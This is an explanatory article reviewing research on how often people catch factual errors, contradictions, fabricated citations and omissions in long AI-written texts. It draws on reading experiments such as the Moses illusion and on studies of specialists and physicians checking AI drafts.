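# How well people detect factual errors and inconsistencies in long AI-generated texts

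## Kinds of error in long texts and how detection is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write summaries of meetings and medical consultations, long answers to research questions, and cited reports that draw on dozens of web pages. Some statements in these texts are wrong or unsupported. In many settings, the main safeguard is a person who reads the text before others rely on it, such as an editor, a doctor who signs a clinical note, or a lawyer about to file a brief. Psychologists, medical researchers and computer scientists have studied how many of the errors these readers catch, using different methods and partly different terms. The results depend on what counts as an error and on how researchers count the errors that nobody noticed.

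### Faithfulness and factuality

Researchers judge a text against two standards, faithfulness and factuality. A text is faithful if everything in it is stated or implied in the source that the person or model worked from. It is factual if its claims are true, whether or not the source supports them.

A generated statement can be true without being faithful to its source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss one system's summary of a news article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The summary, wrong in other respects, correctly put the election in 2016, but the article never mentions the year. A statement can also be faithful to its source but false. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the generated answer that appears with search results,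 presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

The word "hallucination" covers both unfaithfulness to a source and factual error, as *FaithBench* (2024) points out, so a "hallucination rate" may refer to either. A checker can test faithfulness by carefully comparing the text with its source, but may need other evidence to test factuality.

People also disagree about whether adding a true statement that is not in the source is an error. Maynez and colleagues accept such an addition in a news summary if it makes the summary better. Someone checking the minutes of a meeting would not accept a true remark that nobody made there. Even careful readers can disagree about whether a source supports a statement, because they can differ over what it "heavily implies". That phrase comes from the definition adopted in *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023),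 a set of guidelines for judging long summaries. Under this definition, a statement is an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not directly state it, heavily imply it or logically entail it.

### The main kinds of error

Suppose that the authors of a trial report write that 60 adults with migraine took a new tablet for eight weeks, that 38 of them had fewer attacks, that the tablet may therefore help, and that four people stopped because of dizziness. A language model then writes a long text based on the report. It could go wrong in at least these ways:

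| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | "The participants came from Manchester." The report names no place. |
| Contradiction with the source | "The participants took the tablet for twelve weeks." |
| Contradiction within the text | Page 2 has 38 of 60 people improving; page 9 has "fewer than half". |
| Fabricated reference | A citation to a follow-up study that does not exist. |
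| Real reference that does not support the claim | "The tablet also works in children", with a citation to the trial of adults. |
| Overgeneralization | "The tablet prevents migraine." |
| Omission | A summary that leaves out the four people who stopped. |

Showing that a claim is unsupported takes more work than showing that it is contradicted. A checker can refute the twelve-week figure with one line of the trial report. To show that the Manchester claim is unsupported, the checker has to read the entire report, find nothing that supports it, and be confident of not having missed a relevant line.

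Much of the technical literature uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for roughly this division, but not consistently. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic error misrepresents material from the source and an extrinsic error adds material from outside it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines intrinsic errors more narrowly, as those that contradict the source. For example, another summary of the London article called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor, but nothing in it confirms that he had held the office. The phrase is an intrinsic error by the older definition, but arguably just unsupported by the newer one.

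Readers can detect a contradiction within a text without consulting a source, but they have to remember the earlier passage when they reach the later one. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 20 error patterns, drawn from scientists' comments on AI answers about their own papers. Under self-contradiction, it includes answers that assert a claim and later reverse it, and answers that give incompatible values, where each sentence can sound plausible when read alone.

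*SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test set with errors marked phrase by phrase, defines overgeneralization as a change in the strength, scope, certainty or characterization of a claim that keeps some connection to the source. "The tablet prevents migraine" omits the "may", the eight weeks and the 22 people who did not improve, but it contains no invented detail, so a checker who compares only names and numbers will miss the error.

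References can also be fabricated to different degrees. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) grades citations that failed verification by how closely they resemble the most similar publication on record. "Near misses" are corrupted versions of real titles, "distant chimeras" only loosely resemble a real work, and outright fabrications resemble none. *CiteAudit* (2026) catalogues smaller alterations, such as a technical term swapped for a related one or a real author dropped from the list. One auditor might count a missing author as a fabrication and a more lenient one as a slip, so two audits of the same bibliography can produce different totals. Genuine references can also contain invented details. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe one that points to page 13 of a ten-page article.

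Searching a library catalogue exposes many invented references, but to catch a real reference attached to the wrong claim, the checker has to read the cited work. The problem matters most for deep research reports, the long cited reports that AI agents write after searching the web. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates outright hallucinations in such reports from sentences that have no citation and sentences whose citations cover only part of what they assert. Sentences with missing or partial citations may be true, but the reader cannot confirm them from the citations given. The usual score is "citation recall", the fraction of claims that their cited sources support. It measures the quality of the report, not the share of errors that a human checker finds.

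### Why omissions are hard to see

Martin-Boyle and colleagues give an example of an omission. An expert asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The answer was accurate but left out the primary test, which had provided most of the lessons about improving the array. Only a reader who already knew about that test could notice that it was missing.

Omissions are harder to check than the other errors in the table because they leave no passage to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Every line of a summary can be correct even though the summary omits a crucial condition. The checker has to start with the source, decide what belongs in the text, and look for it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, propose this procedure for AI systems that check clinical notes: list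 the facts that the consultation established, then look for each one in the note. The checker then answers a yes-or-no question about each fact instead of the open question "is anything missing?" Someone still has to decide which facts were important enough to keep, because any summary leaves things out.

Psychologists call people's failure to notice missing information omission neglect. People tend to treat a partial description as if it were complete, or to assume that the missing features resemble the ones they can see. According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022), people are more sensitive to omissions when they have expertise or have settled their criteria in advance. This research mostly concerns shoppers and products, so applying it to document checking is an inference, and it may not hold for all professionals.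 Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, perhaps because they know what a note should contain.

### Recall, precision and the errors nobody saw

Take a report with 200 statements, of which 20 are wrong. A checker flags 15 statements, and 12 of the 15 really are wrong.

- Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags: 12 of 20, or 60%.
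- The miss rate is the remaining share: 8 of 20, or 40%.
- Precision is the share of flags that mark real errors: 12 of 15, or 80%.
- A false alarm is a correct statement that the checker flags. There are 3 among the 180 correct statements, a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

None of these numbers means much alone. A checker who flags all 200 statements has 100% recall but 10% precision, while one who flags only a single glaring mistake has 100% precision but 5% recall. The results also depend on whether researchers score whole documents, sentences, or atomic claims (short statements that carry one fact each), because a reader can rightly suspect that a document contains an error without having found it.

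Precision is fairly easy to measure, since somebody only has to check the 15 flags. Measuring recall requires knowing that there were 20 errors in total, including the eight the checker missed. Researchers can therefore calculate a miss rate only if they have an independent list of the true errors. They get one either by planting errors in a text or by having reviewers go through it exhaustively afterwards.

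Both methods can produce a faulty list of errors. A text may have contained errors before the experimenter planted any, and a checker who finds one of those will appear to have raised a false alarm. Fox and colleagues considered using clinicians' notes as their standard of correctness, but the notes disagreed so often with the transcripts of the same consultations that the team built its answer key from the transcripts. A later review includes only the errors that the reviewers found. If the report above contained 30 errors and the reviewers found 20, the checker's 12 hits amount to a recall of 40%, but the published figure would be 60%. Miss rates from later reviews therefore tend to be too low.

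### Agreement between annotators

When no list of true errors exists, researchers often ask several people to label the same text independently and measure how closely their labels match. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes the main statistics, and an example shows how they differ. Two annotators, A and B, read the same 1,000 passages and each flag 50 as wrong, but only 10 passages are flagged by both.

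| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A does not flag | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Percentage agreement is the share of passages with matching labels. Here, the labels match on 10 plus 910 of the 1,000 passages, or 92%. An annotator who flagged nothing would agree with A more often, on 950 passages, or 95%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce. With P<sub>o</sub> for the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

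κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>).

If A and B each flagged 5% of the passages at random, both would flag a given passage 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and neither would flag it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 90.5%. With observed agreement of 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

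Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance: α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>. A and B disagree on 8% of passages, and two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 2,000 would differ about 9.5% of the time, so alpha also comes to about 0.16. Alpha can differ slightly from kappa because it pools everyone's labels, while kappa uses each annotator's own rate of flagging. The gap widens when one annotator flags far more than the other. Alpha also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which is useful when nobody has read the whole of a long document. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, though James warns against treating any such threshold as universal.

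Both annotators flagged only 10 of the 90 passages that at least one of them flagged. Nearly all of the 92% agreement comes from passages that neither flagged. Raw agreement can therefore be high even when annotators disagree almost completely about which passages are wrong. This is normal in error detection because errors usually make up a small part of a long text.

Kappa also has a weakness, which *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains as the "kappa paradox". When one label dominates, chance agreement comes close to observed agreement, and small fluctuations change kappa greatly. Suppose two annotators each flag a single passage out of 100. If they pick the same one, kappa is 1. If they pick different ones, it falls just below 0, although they agree on 98 passages. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement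 alongside kappa and alpha. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives about 0.91 for the 1,000 passages. That is a reasonable summary of how A and B label a typical passage, but the low kappa is a better guide for someone who wants the errors found, because they care about the 90 passages that A, B or both flagged.

Agreement statistics can't show which reader is right. If all 90 flagged passages contain errors, A and B each missed at least 40 errors. If only the 10 passages that both readers flagged contain errors, each reader raised 40 false alarms and may have missed nothing. Kappa is 0.16 in both cases. Two readers can also agree perfectly while missing the same errors.

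If every flag marks a real error, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many errors both readers missed. B caught 10 of A's 50 errors, which suggests that B catches about a fifth of all errors. Since B found 50, the total should be near 250, including 160 that neither reader found. The mathematician George Pólya proposed the general rule in 1975. If two proofreaders find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common, the total is about *ab*/*c*. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that the rule works well for texts with many errors when the readers are independent and each has a fixed chance of catching any error.

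Some real errors are easier to catch than others, and Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that models that assume a fixed chance of detection can then be extremely misleading. Both readers catch the easy errors, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that capture-recapture estimates are substantially too low with fewer than four inspectors. False alarms make the estimate too high. If half of each annotator's flags were mistaken and the ten shared ones were real, the formula would give about 63 errors instead of 250 once the mistaken flags were removed.

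### Kinds of evidence

In reading experiments, psychologists give people a passage with a contradiction or false statement and see who notices. These experiments show what people miss in ordinary reading, and they often use short texts and readers who weren't asked to check for errors. Experiments with planted errors give proper miss rates, but only for errors that someone designed. Annotation studies can cover the errors that models make on their own. If reviewers recheck the first annotators' labels, they can show how many errors those annotators missed, though only the errors that the reviewers themselves find. Published failures, such as a court filing that cites invented cases, prove that errors got past people with good reason to check, but they can't give a miss rate because nobody counts the errors that other editors and lawyers caught in time. Trials that give AI assistance to only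 some checkers can measure how much it helps, at least for the tool and documents in the trial.

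## Reading experiments: contradictions and false statements that readers miss

Decades before language models could write prose, psychologists were measuring how often readers overlook errors. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) made contradictions about as easy to spot as possible. They told 94 psychology students that some texts contained contradictions, asked the students to find them, and explained two examples in a practice text. The students worked at their own pace, with the whole text in front of them.

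Each student read three texts, on the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media. In two of the texts, the last sentence contradicted the one before it, and the other text had no contradiction. Half the students read single paragraphs, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones.

The researchers also varied the wording. In the politics text, the second-to-last sentence describes voters' preferences as continually fluctuating. One version of the last sentence then explains "this stability", where "this" presents stability as "given" information that the text has already mentioned. The other version presents stability as "new" information, concluding that confusion keeps citizens out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions".

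After each text, the students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an "illusion of knowing" whenever a student missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4.

| Length of text | Wording of the contradiction | Students who missed it | Students with an illusion of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Given | 5 of 47 (11%) | 3 of 47 (6%) |
| One paragraph | New | 15 of 47 (32%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
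| Three paragraphs | Given | 17 of 47 (36%) | 11 of 47 (23%) |
| Three paragraphs | New | 29 of 47 (62%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |

The highest miss rate, calculated from the raw counts, is 62%. The paper's discussion gives 51%, but that figure is the rate of illusions.

Adding two paragraphs roughly tripled the misses for one wording and doubled them for the other, although the contradictory sentences were identical and still adjacent. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that a longer text gives readers more ideas to connect the last sentence to, so they are less likely to connect it to the one it contradicts. Greater reluctance to flag problems doesn't explain the misses, because in texts without contradictions, students wrongly flagged the last two sentences 15% of the time after one paragraph and 19% after three. A few careless readers don't seem to account for the misses either. In the three-paragraph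 group, 18 students missed neither contradiction, 23 missed one and 6 missed both, which is close to what chance would produce if everyone were equally likely to miss one. But this is a weak test because each student had only two chances, and three paragraphs are too few to settle whether readers miss more errors in long documents.

Students may also have missed some contradictions because they found a reasonable way to reconcile the statements. In the "new" version of the Black Death text, a statement that landlords had far fewer serfs comes right before the conclusion that the number of "available workers" rose because the feudal bond had broken. A student could take this to mean that there were fewer workers overall but more who could be hired.

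The same researchers had earlier run two unpublished pilots with a 1,600-word introduction to size constancy, the tendency to see an object as the same size at different distances. A sentence near the end contradicted something the earlier text implied but never stated. Nobody told the readers to look for contradictions. In the first pilot, 92% of 24 readers were fairly or very certain that they had understood the contradictory passage. In the second, the researchers warned readers that some versions were hard to understand and asked them to judge the passage against what came before. Even so, 95% were confident, and in interviews afterwards nobody reported having noticed the contradiction. But only 63% had felt sure they understood one earlier passage, and 47% another, so many of them may not have understood enough to notice the contradiction.

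### Why readers overlook a contradiction

Readers may miss a contradiction because they fail to retain one of the two statements, or because they retain both but never compare them. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* describes both possibilities in elementary school children. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, Otero and Kintsch (1992) gave people brief paragraphs containing contradictory statements and later asked them to recall what they had read. People who had missed the contradiction often recalled only one of the statements, or neither, which is evidence of the first possibility. Others showed a third possibility by explaining the conflict away.

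To account for both patterns, Otero and Kintsch used the construction-integration model of reading. In this model, a reader first builds a loose network from the statements in a text and the knowledge those statements bring to mind. Ideas that fit well with many others then grow stronger, and ideas that fit badly fade. All readers give more weight to statements that seem important. In their simulation, Otero and Kintsch assumed that people who miss contradictions do this too strongly, because they trust their overall interpretation of the text, or their prior beliefs, too much. A statement that conflicts with the interpretation then drops out of the network or is distorted to fit.

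Later experiments suggest that forgetting only partly explains why readers miss contradictions. In *Text validation*, Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023) found, as earlier studies had, that people tend to read a sentence more slowly when it conflicts with something earlier in a story. Psychologists long took this slowing as a sign that readers check texts effectively, but people in these experiments overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies when asked to judge whether the sentences were consistent. When the researchers turned the same sentences into direct questions, people answered as accurately about the inconsistent material as about the consistent material, so they apparently remembered the earlier fact but hadn't used it.

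Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, replicated the judgment task in a preregistered experiment with 180 adults. In one of their 20 stories, two friends in a park watch some men playing cards. After about 70 words of unrelated background, one of the friends wants to go back to the chess game. Participants judged whether each sentence was consistent as they reached it, but missed 43% of the contradictions. They wrongly rejected about 4% of the matching sentences in consistent stories. Seven people called every sentence consistent, but excluding them would lower the miss rate by only about two percentage points.

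Adding a picture of the card game made no reliable difference. When only a picture showed the conflicting detail and the text just mentioned "a game", people missed even more contradictions. In a memory test after all the stories, about 70% of answers about the contradictory stories named the first version, such as the card game, and about another 10% named both. Most participants therefore remembered the detail that should have exposed the error. Frick and Schüler don't report the memory results separately for people who missed the contradiction, so forgetting could explain some of the misses.

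According to one theory, readers process inconsistencies in two steps. First, a fast, automatic process compares each new sentence with whatever that sentence brings to mind, and a mismatch slows the reader down. Then the reader deliberately works out what is wrong, which takes effort and depends on the reader's goals. Many readers seem to stop after the first step. They also may not look back, even when the text is in view. *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?* (2019) reports that people resolved difficulties without much rereading of earlier passages. When a later word referred wrongly to something mentioned before, the time people spent on it depended on how closely its meaning overlapped with that of the right word, not on whether it was correct.

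### False statements that readers know to be false

Readers can also overlook a conflict with something they already know. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked college students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's and the researchers had told them that some questions contained wrong names. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It depends on the two people being similar, since nobody missed the error when the researchers replaced Moses with Nixon. But the similarity can be superficial. According to *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, people usually accept a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke on first stepping onto the moon, although the astronaut was Neil Armstrong.

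The effect persists when people have unlimited time. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, gave 100 Americans 20 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted in this way. One option was that the question could not be answered as written, and the instructions said this would sometimes be correct. Participants first answered within five seconds while holding a pattern in memory, then answered again with no time limit. They answered 20% of the distorted questions correctly at first and 36% after reflection. They reached 92% on the undistorted versions, so lack of knowledge explains little of the gap.

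These results also qualify the idea of an illusion of knowing. In their quick first answers, people who fell for a distorted question were 72% confident on average, compared with 90% for correct answers to sound questions, so they had apparently registered some part of the problem. Glenberg's counts show a similar but weaker pattern. In the one-paragraph texts, students gave high ratings in half of the cases where they missed the contradiction and 77% of those where they found it, compared with 76% and 83% in the three-paragraph texts. A reader's slight doubt may therefore be worth acting on, but Beucler and colleagues found that people were most confident in their wrong answers on the questions that fooled the most people.

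Linda Baker found the same kind of oversight in ordinary expository prose. *Evaluating information for truthfulness* (Baker and Wagner, 1987) describes her 1985 study, in which college students read a passage about governors and legislators that mentioned Ronald Reagan's time "as governor of Montana". When Baker asked the students to underline anything hard to understand, 24% picked out the error. When she told them that some passages contained facts that conflicted with what they knew, 51% picked it out. Most of the students later confirmed that they knew Reagan had governed California. The warning doubled detection, but it specified the kind of problem to look for, unlike a general notice that AI can make mistakes.

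Experts make fewer of these mistakes, but they still make some. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked graduate students in biology and history to watch for errors while answering questions from both fields. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners, the prospectors of the California gold rush, were searching for oil. The students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later, but they still missed some, even when the wrong word was bold and underlined. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes judge truth by whether a statement seems about right, without retrieving the fact. Graduate students are not senior specialists, but the finding makes it risky to assume that knowing a subject is enough to catch errors in it.

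### How wording hides an error

Baker and Wagner suspected that the grammar of the Montana sentence had helped to hide the mistake. The false detail was in an introductory phrase, while the main clause was about inviting legislators home. To test this, they wrote pairs of sentences that made the same false claim in different places. One pair stated that bloodletting, a practice once thought to remove poisons from the blood, generally involved rats. One version had this claim in the main clause, and the other had it in a subordinate clause between commas.

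In the first experiment, 32 students listened to 64 sentences and judged each one true or false. They caught 16.0 of 18 false facts in main clauses and 14.6 of 18 in subordinate clauses, so they missed 11% and 19%.

In the second experiment, 63 students read paragraphs of about 95 words, which they could reread as often as they liked. The researchers adjusted the scores for facts that a student turned out not to know. Students who read sentences with a subordinate clause caught 80% of the false facts in the main clause and 69% of those in the subordinate clause. When the researchers joined the two facts with "and" instead, students caught 78% of the errors that came first and 79% of those that came second. Students could also recognize about 90% of the false details afterwards, wherever they had appeared, so they had read the subordinate clauses but examined them less critically.

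Glenberg's students missed more contradictions when the wording presented the information as new, whereas Baker and Wagner's missed more false facts when the wording presented them as background to be taken as given. Baker and Wagner explain this apparent conflict by what each task required. To catch Glenberg's contradictions, readers had to compare two sentences in the text. Readers who saw "this stability" had reason to look back for the stability already mentioned, where they would find fluctuation instead. Those who saw "thus stabilizing political opinions" had no such reason. To catch a false fact about bloodletting, readers had to compare the sentence with their own knowledge. Earlier sentences could not help, and the subordinate clause marked the detail as incidental, so they paid closer attention to other details.

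On this explanation, readers catch an error when the wording prompts the right comparison. A reference back to an earlier statement prompts them to compare the claim with the text, and emphasis prompts them to compare it with what they already know. The explanation fits both sets of results, but Baker and Wagner proposed it afterwards, and neither team varied both features in one experiment. The effects also differed in size, with the "new" wording raising misses by 21 to 26 percentage points in Glenberg's experiment and the subordinate clauses raising them by 8 to 11 in Baker and Wagner's. In *Validating presupposed versus focused text information*, Singer, Solar and Spear (2017) concluded from four experiments that readers can successfully check background information, too.

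### Whether the two kinds of conflict are different tasks

To notice a contradiction within a text, the reader needs an earlier statement, which is still on the page, whereas noticing a conflict with prior knowledge requires a fact from memory. The division isn't perfect, because even noticing that a car can't be both solid blue and solid red takes some knowledge of colors.

*Validation* (van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek, 2018) compared how readers respond to sentences that conflict with what they already know and sentences that conflict with the preceding text. Participants read texts about well-known historical topics, one sentence at a time. A key sentence was either true or false, for example that the Statue of Liberty was or was not delivered to the United States, and the preceding sentences made it seem either likely or unlikely. Both kinds of conflict affected how people read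 the key sentence, but only false facts also affected how they read the next one.

*Differentiating Text-Based and Knowledge-Based Validation Processes during Reading* (Van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek, 2020) tracked the eye movements of 47 Dutch speakers who could see each text in full. Conflicts with earlier text and conflicts with readers' knowledge disrupted reading in different ways from an early stage, and conflicts with knowledge caused longer and more widespread disruption. Readers with a larger working memory did not handle either kind differently. Brain scans from a related study also suggested that the two kinds of conflict involve partly separate processes.

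The comparison wasn't quite even, however. The false sentences contradicted well-known facts, while the preceding sentences were historically correct and only cast doubt on the key sentence, for instance by describing problems with the statue's construction. The longer disruption might therefore reflect a stronger conflict. These measurements also record how people read, and Singer's experiments show that people can slow down at an error without becoming aware of it. Frick and Schüler cite research in which reading-time measures and explicit detection were only weakly related. The evidence favors two partly different processes, but it can't show whether people who are good at catching false facts are also good at catching a contradiction between pages 2 and 9.

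### How far the results apply to checking

Most of these readers were students, and the rest were mainly young adults recruited online. The researchers wrote or adapted the texts, nearly all of which were a few paragraphs or shorter, and the tasks didn't involve looking anything up. An editor or a doctor has more at stake and can search for a fact or open a source. Looking things up should help most with false statements, because a checker can verify a claim without already knowing the answer, but the checker must first decide that the claim needs checking.

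In other respects, the experiments may have made detection easier than it is at work. Two-thirds of Glenberg's texts contained a contradiction, and about two-thirds of the sentences in Baker and Wagner's first experiment were false. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, in *Memory and the Moses illusion* (2010), found that people caught distorted questions more often when there were more of them. If the same holds for documents, a reader who has just read 50 correct statements in a row may be less likely to question the next one.

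## Experiments with errors planted in AI-written text

Professionals who check AI-written text usually know the subject, and they can open a source or search for a fact. To find out how much this helps, researchers have tested whether doctors and doctoral students catch errors in such text. In most of these experiments the researchers planted the errors, and in others they identified mistakes that a model had made by itself.

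### Specialists checking reports in their own field

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested specialists on deep research reports. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each of whom had published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the area they would check. They chose students over professors because senior researchers had often been less alert to fine details in pilot work.

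Each specialist wrote six research questions on narrow topics that they had published on or knew well. The questions had to require several sources and be answerable from public literature. Three AI systems then wrote reports on them, and each specialist picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each system.

A report of this kind can contain hundreds of claims, so the specialists checked a sample of about 40 sentences from each. The sampling favored sentences central to the report's argument and sentences that an automatic fact-checker had flagged as doubtful. For each one, the specialist consulted the literature, chose a verdict and wrote a brief justification. Specialists marked a sentence as supported only if the evidence backed every factual claim in it, and otherwise as inconclusive or contradictory.

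About a quarter of the sentences were hidden tests to which the researchers knew the answer. The specialists knew that such tests existed and that they had to pass them to receive full pay, but not which sentences they were. The researchers aimed for four false test claims to every true one. To make the false ones, they altered real sentences from the reports, imitating mistakes that they had seen AI systems make at three stages of research:

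- At the collection stage, a system finds the wrong material. It invents a reference, for instance, or credits a claim to the wrong work.
- At the analysis stage, it misreads the evidence, reverses cause and effect, or merges separate facts into a misleading claim.
- At the generalization stage, it stretches a finding too far or drops a qualifier, as in the claim that the tablet in the migraine trial "prevents migraine".

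This method saved work because the researchers only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error. For the true test claims, they chose sentences that made a narrow claim and cited a source for it. A language model and then a person checked that the source supported the claim.

Working without AI help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although they reported high confidence in their verdicts.

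This is a poor score for this set of claims, though slightly better than a coin toss would give. Of the 143 claims, 120 were false, so rejecting every claim unread would have scored 84%. The specialists scored well below that because they accepted many false claims.

The miss rate must lie within a fairly narrow range. An accuracy of 60.8% means 87 right answers and 56 wrong ones. Only 23 test claims were true, so at most 23 of the wrong answers were false alarms, and at least 33 were errors that a specialist accepted. The specialists therefore missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 errors, or 28% to 47%. If they recognized most of the true claims, which were simple and came with a citation, the miss rate was near the top of that range. (This calculation treats "inconclusive" as a correct verdict on a false claim.)

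The specialists' misses seem to be real mistakes rather than faults in the answer key. About a month after the main work, the researchers showed the specialists how they had constructed the test claims, and the specialists agreed with the intended verdict in 99.3% of cases. The specialists also reached 90.9% accuracy in later rounds, when AI agents gave them verdicts and evidence to assess. They could recognize most of the errors once they had the relevant evidence, so their main difficulty was finding it.

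Limited time probably contributed to the specialists' missing errors. Huang and colleagues put the total expert work at just over 400 hours, including that of their own annotators, and about two-thirds of the effort on the test set went into this first round. That allows at most about 25 minutes per claim, whereas a single difficult claim could take hours in the pilot. Pilot annotators also grew less accurate as they worked through a long report, so shorter sessions might have helped the specialists too.

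The number of participants was also small, probably about five, since the test set covers 15 reports and each specialist chose three. One careless checker could have noticeably changed the result.

It is harder to say whether planted errors were a fair substitute for natural ones. The researchers modeled them on real failures, but someone who deliberately alters a sentence may produce subtler or more obvious errors than a model does. The sample also contained many natural errors. The final verdicts classed 27.0% of the claims as unsupported, not counting the 120 planted errors. The sampling favored doubtful claims, so this is not an error rate for whole reports. With the planted errors included, about two in five of the claims the specialists saw were unsupported. People catch more distorted questions when such questions are frequent, so the specialists may have been more alert than someone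 checking a more accurate report.

### Doctors editing replies to patients

The specialists had to judge every sentence, whereas a doctor editing an AI draft can send it without doing so. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to a summary by the PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts were faulty.

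Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Most of the physicians left each of these errors in place. According to a digest by epocrates, a medical reference service, each error was handled inadequately by 13 to 15 of the 20. On average, physicians missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Even so, 90% agreed afterwards that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

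Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 failed to fix each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without fixing the error. Some of them may have noticed something wrong and corrected it only partly. The experiment therefore measured how many errors physicians left uncorrected, which may be more than the number they failed to notice.

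Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because every physician saw the same proportion of faulty drafts. All 20 physicians also worked from AI drafts, so we don't know how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their replies from scratch.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the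 time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Scores on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

These averages understate the harm from the planted errors because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well when the recommendation was sound, and the cases were about equally difficult, the second group's first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with a planted error.

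Most physicians in the trial apparently reached the right diagnosis despite bad advice, whereas most of Biro's physicians sent the bad advice on. One likely reason is that those in the trial had to make their own diagnosis. But the trial did not measure error detection directly, because a physician who ignored the recommendation would have scored as well as one who read and rejected it.

### Cases where review worked

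Emergency physicians in Seoul did much better with a mistake that a model had made by itself. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, asked six physicians to write discharge notes for 50 past cases. They first wrote all the notes by hand, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 seconds.

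The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This shows that review can catch a fabrication, even at this speed and when fabrications are rare. But the result comes from one error. Even if that error were typical, an exact 95% confidence interval for the share of physicians who would catch it runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. These physicians had also worked through each patient's record shortly beforehand, which a doctor reviewing an AI draft may not have done.

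The same audit found six omissions. The researchers checked 36 notes handwritten by the physicians for the missing items, and 21 lacked them. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the details were not critical to safety. Alternatively, doctors and the model may tend to overlook the same things, in which case a doctor's review would be a weak safeguard against those omissions. The audit did not establish whether the physicians restored the items when they edited the drafts.

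Editing also did not make the notes more correct overall. Three senior emergency physicians, who did not know how each note had been produced, rated correctness from 1 to 5. They gave the unedited drafts an average of 4.45, the edited drafts 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. The raters agreed only modestly about correctness, so the small drop after editing may not matter much. Still, an editor could remove a conspicuous invention while adding other faults or cutting useful details.

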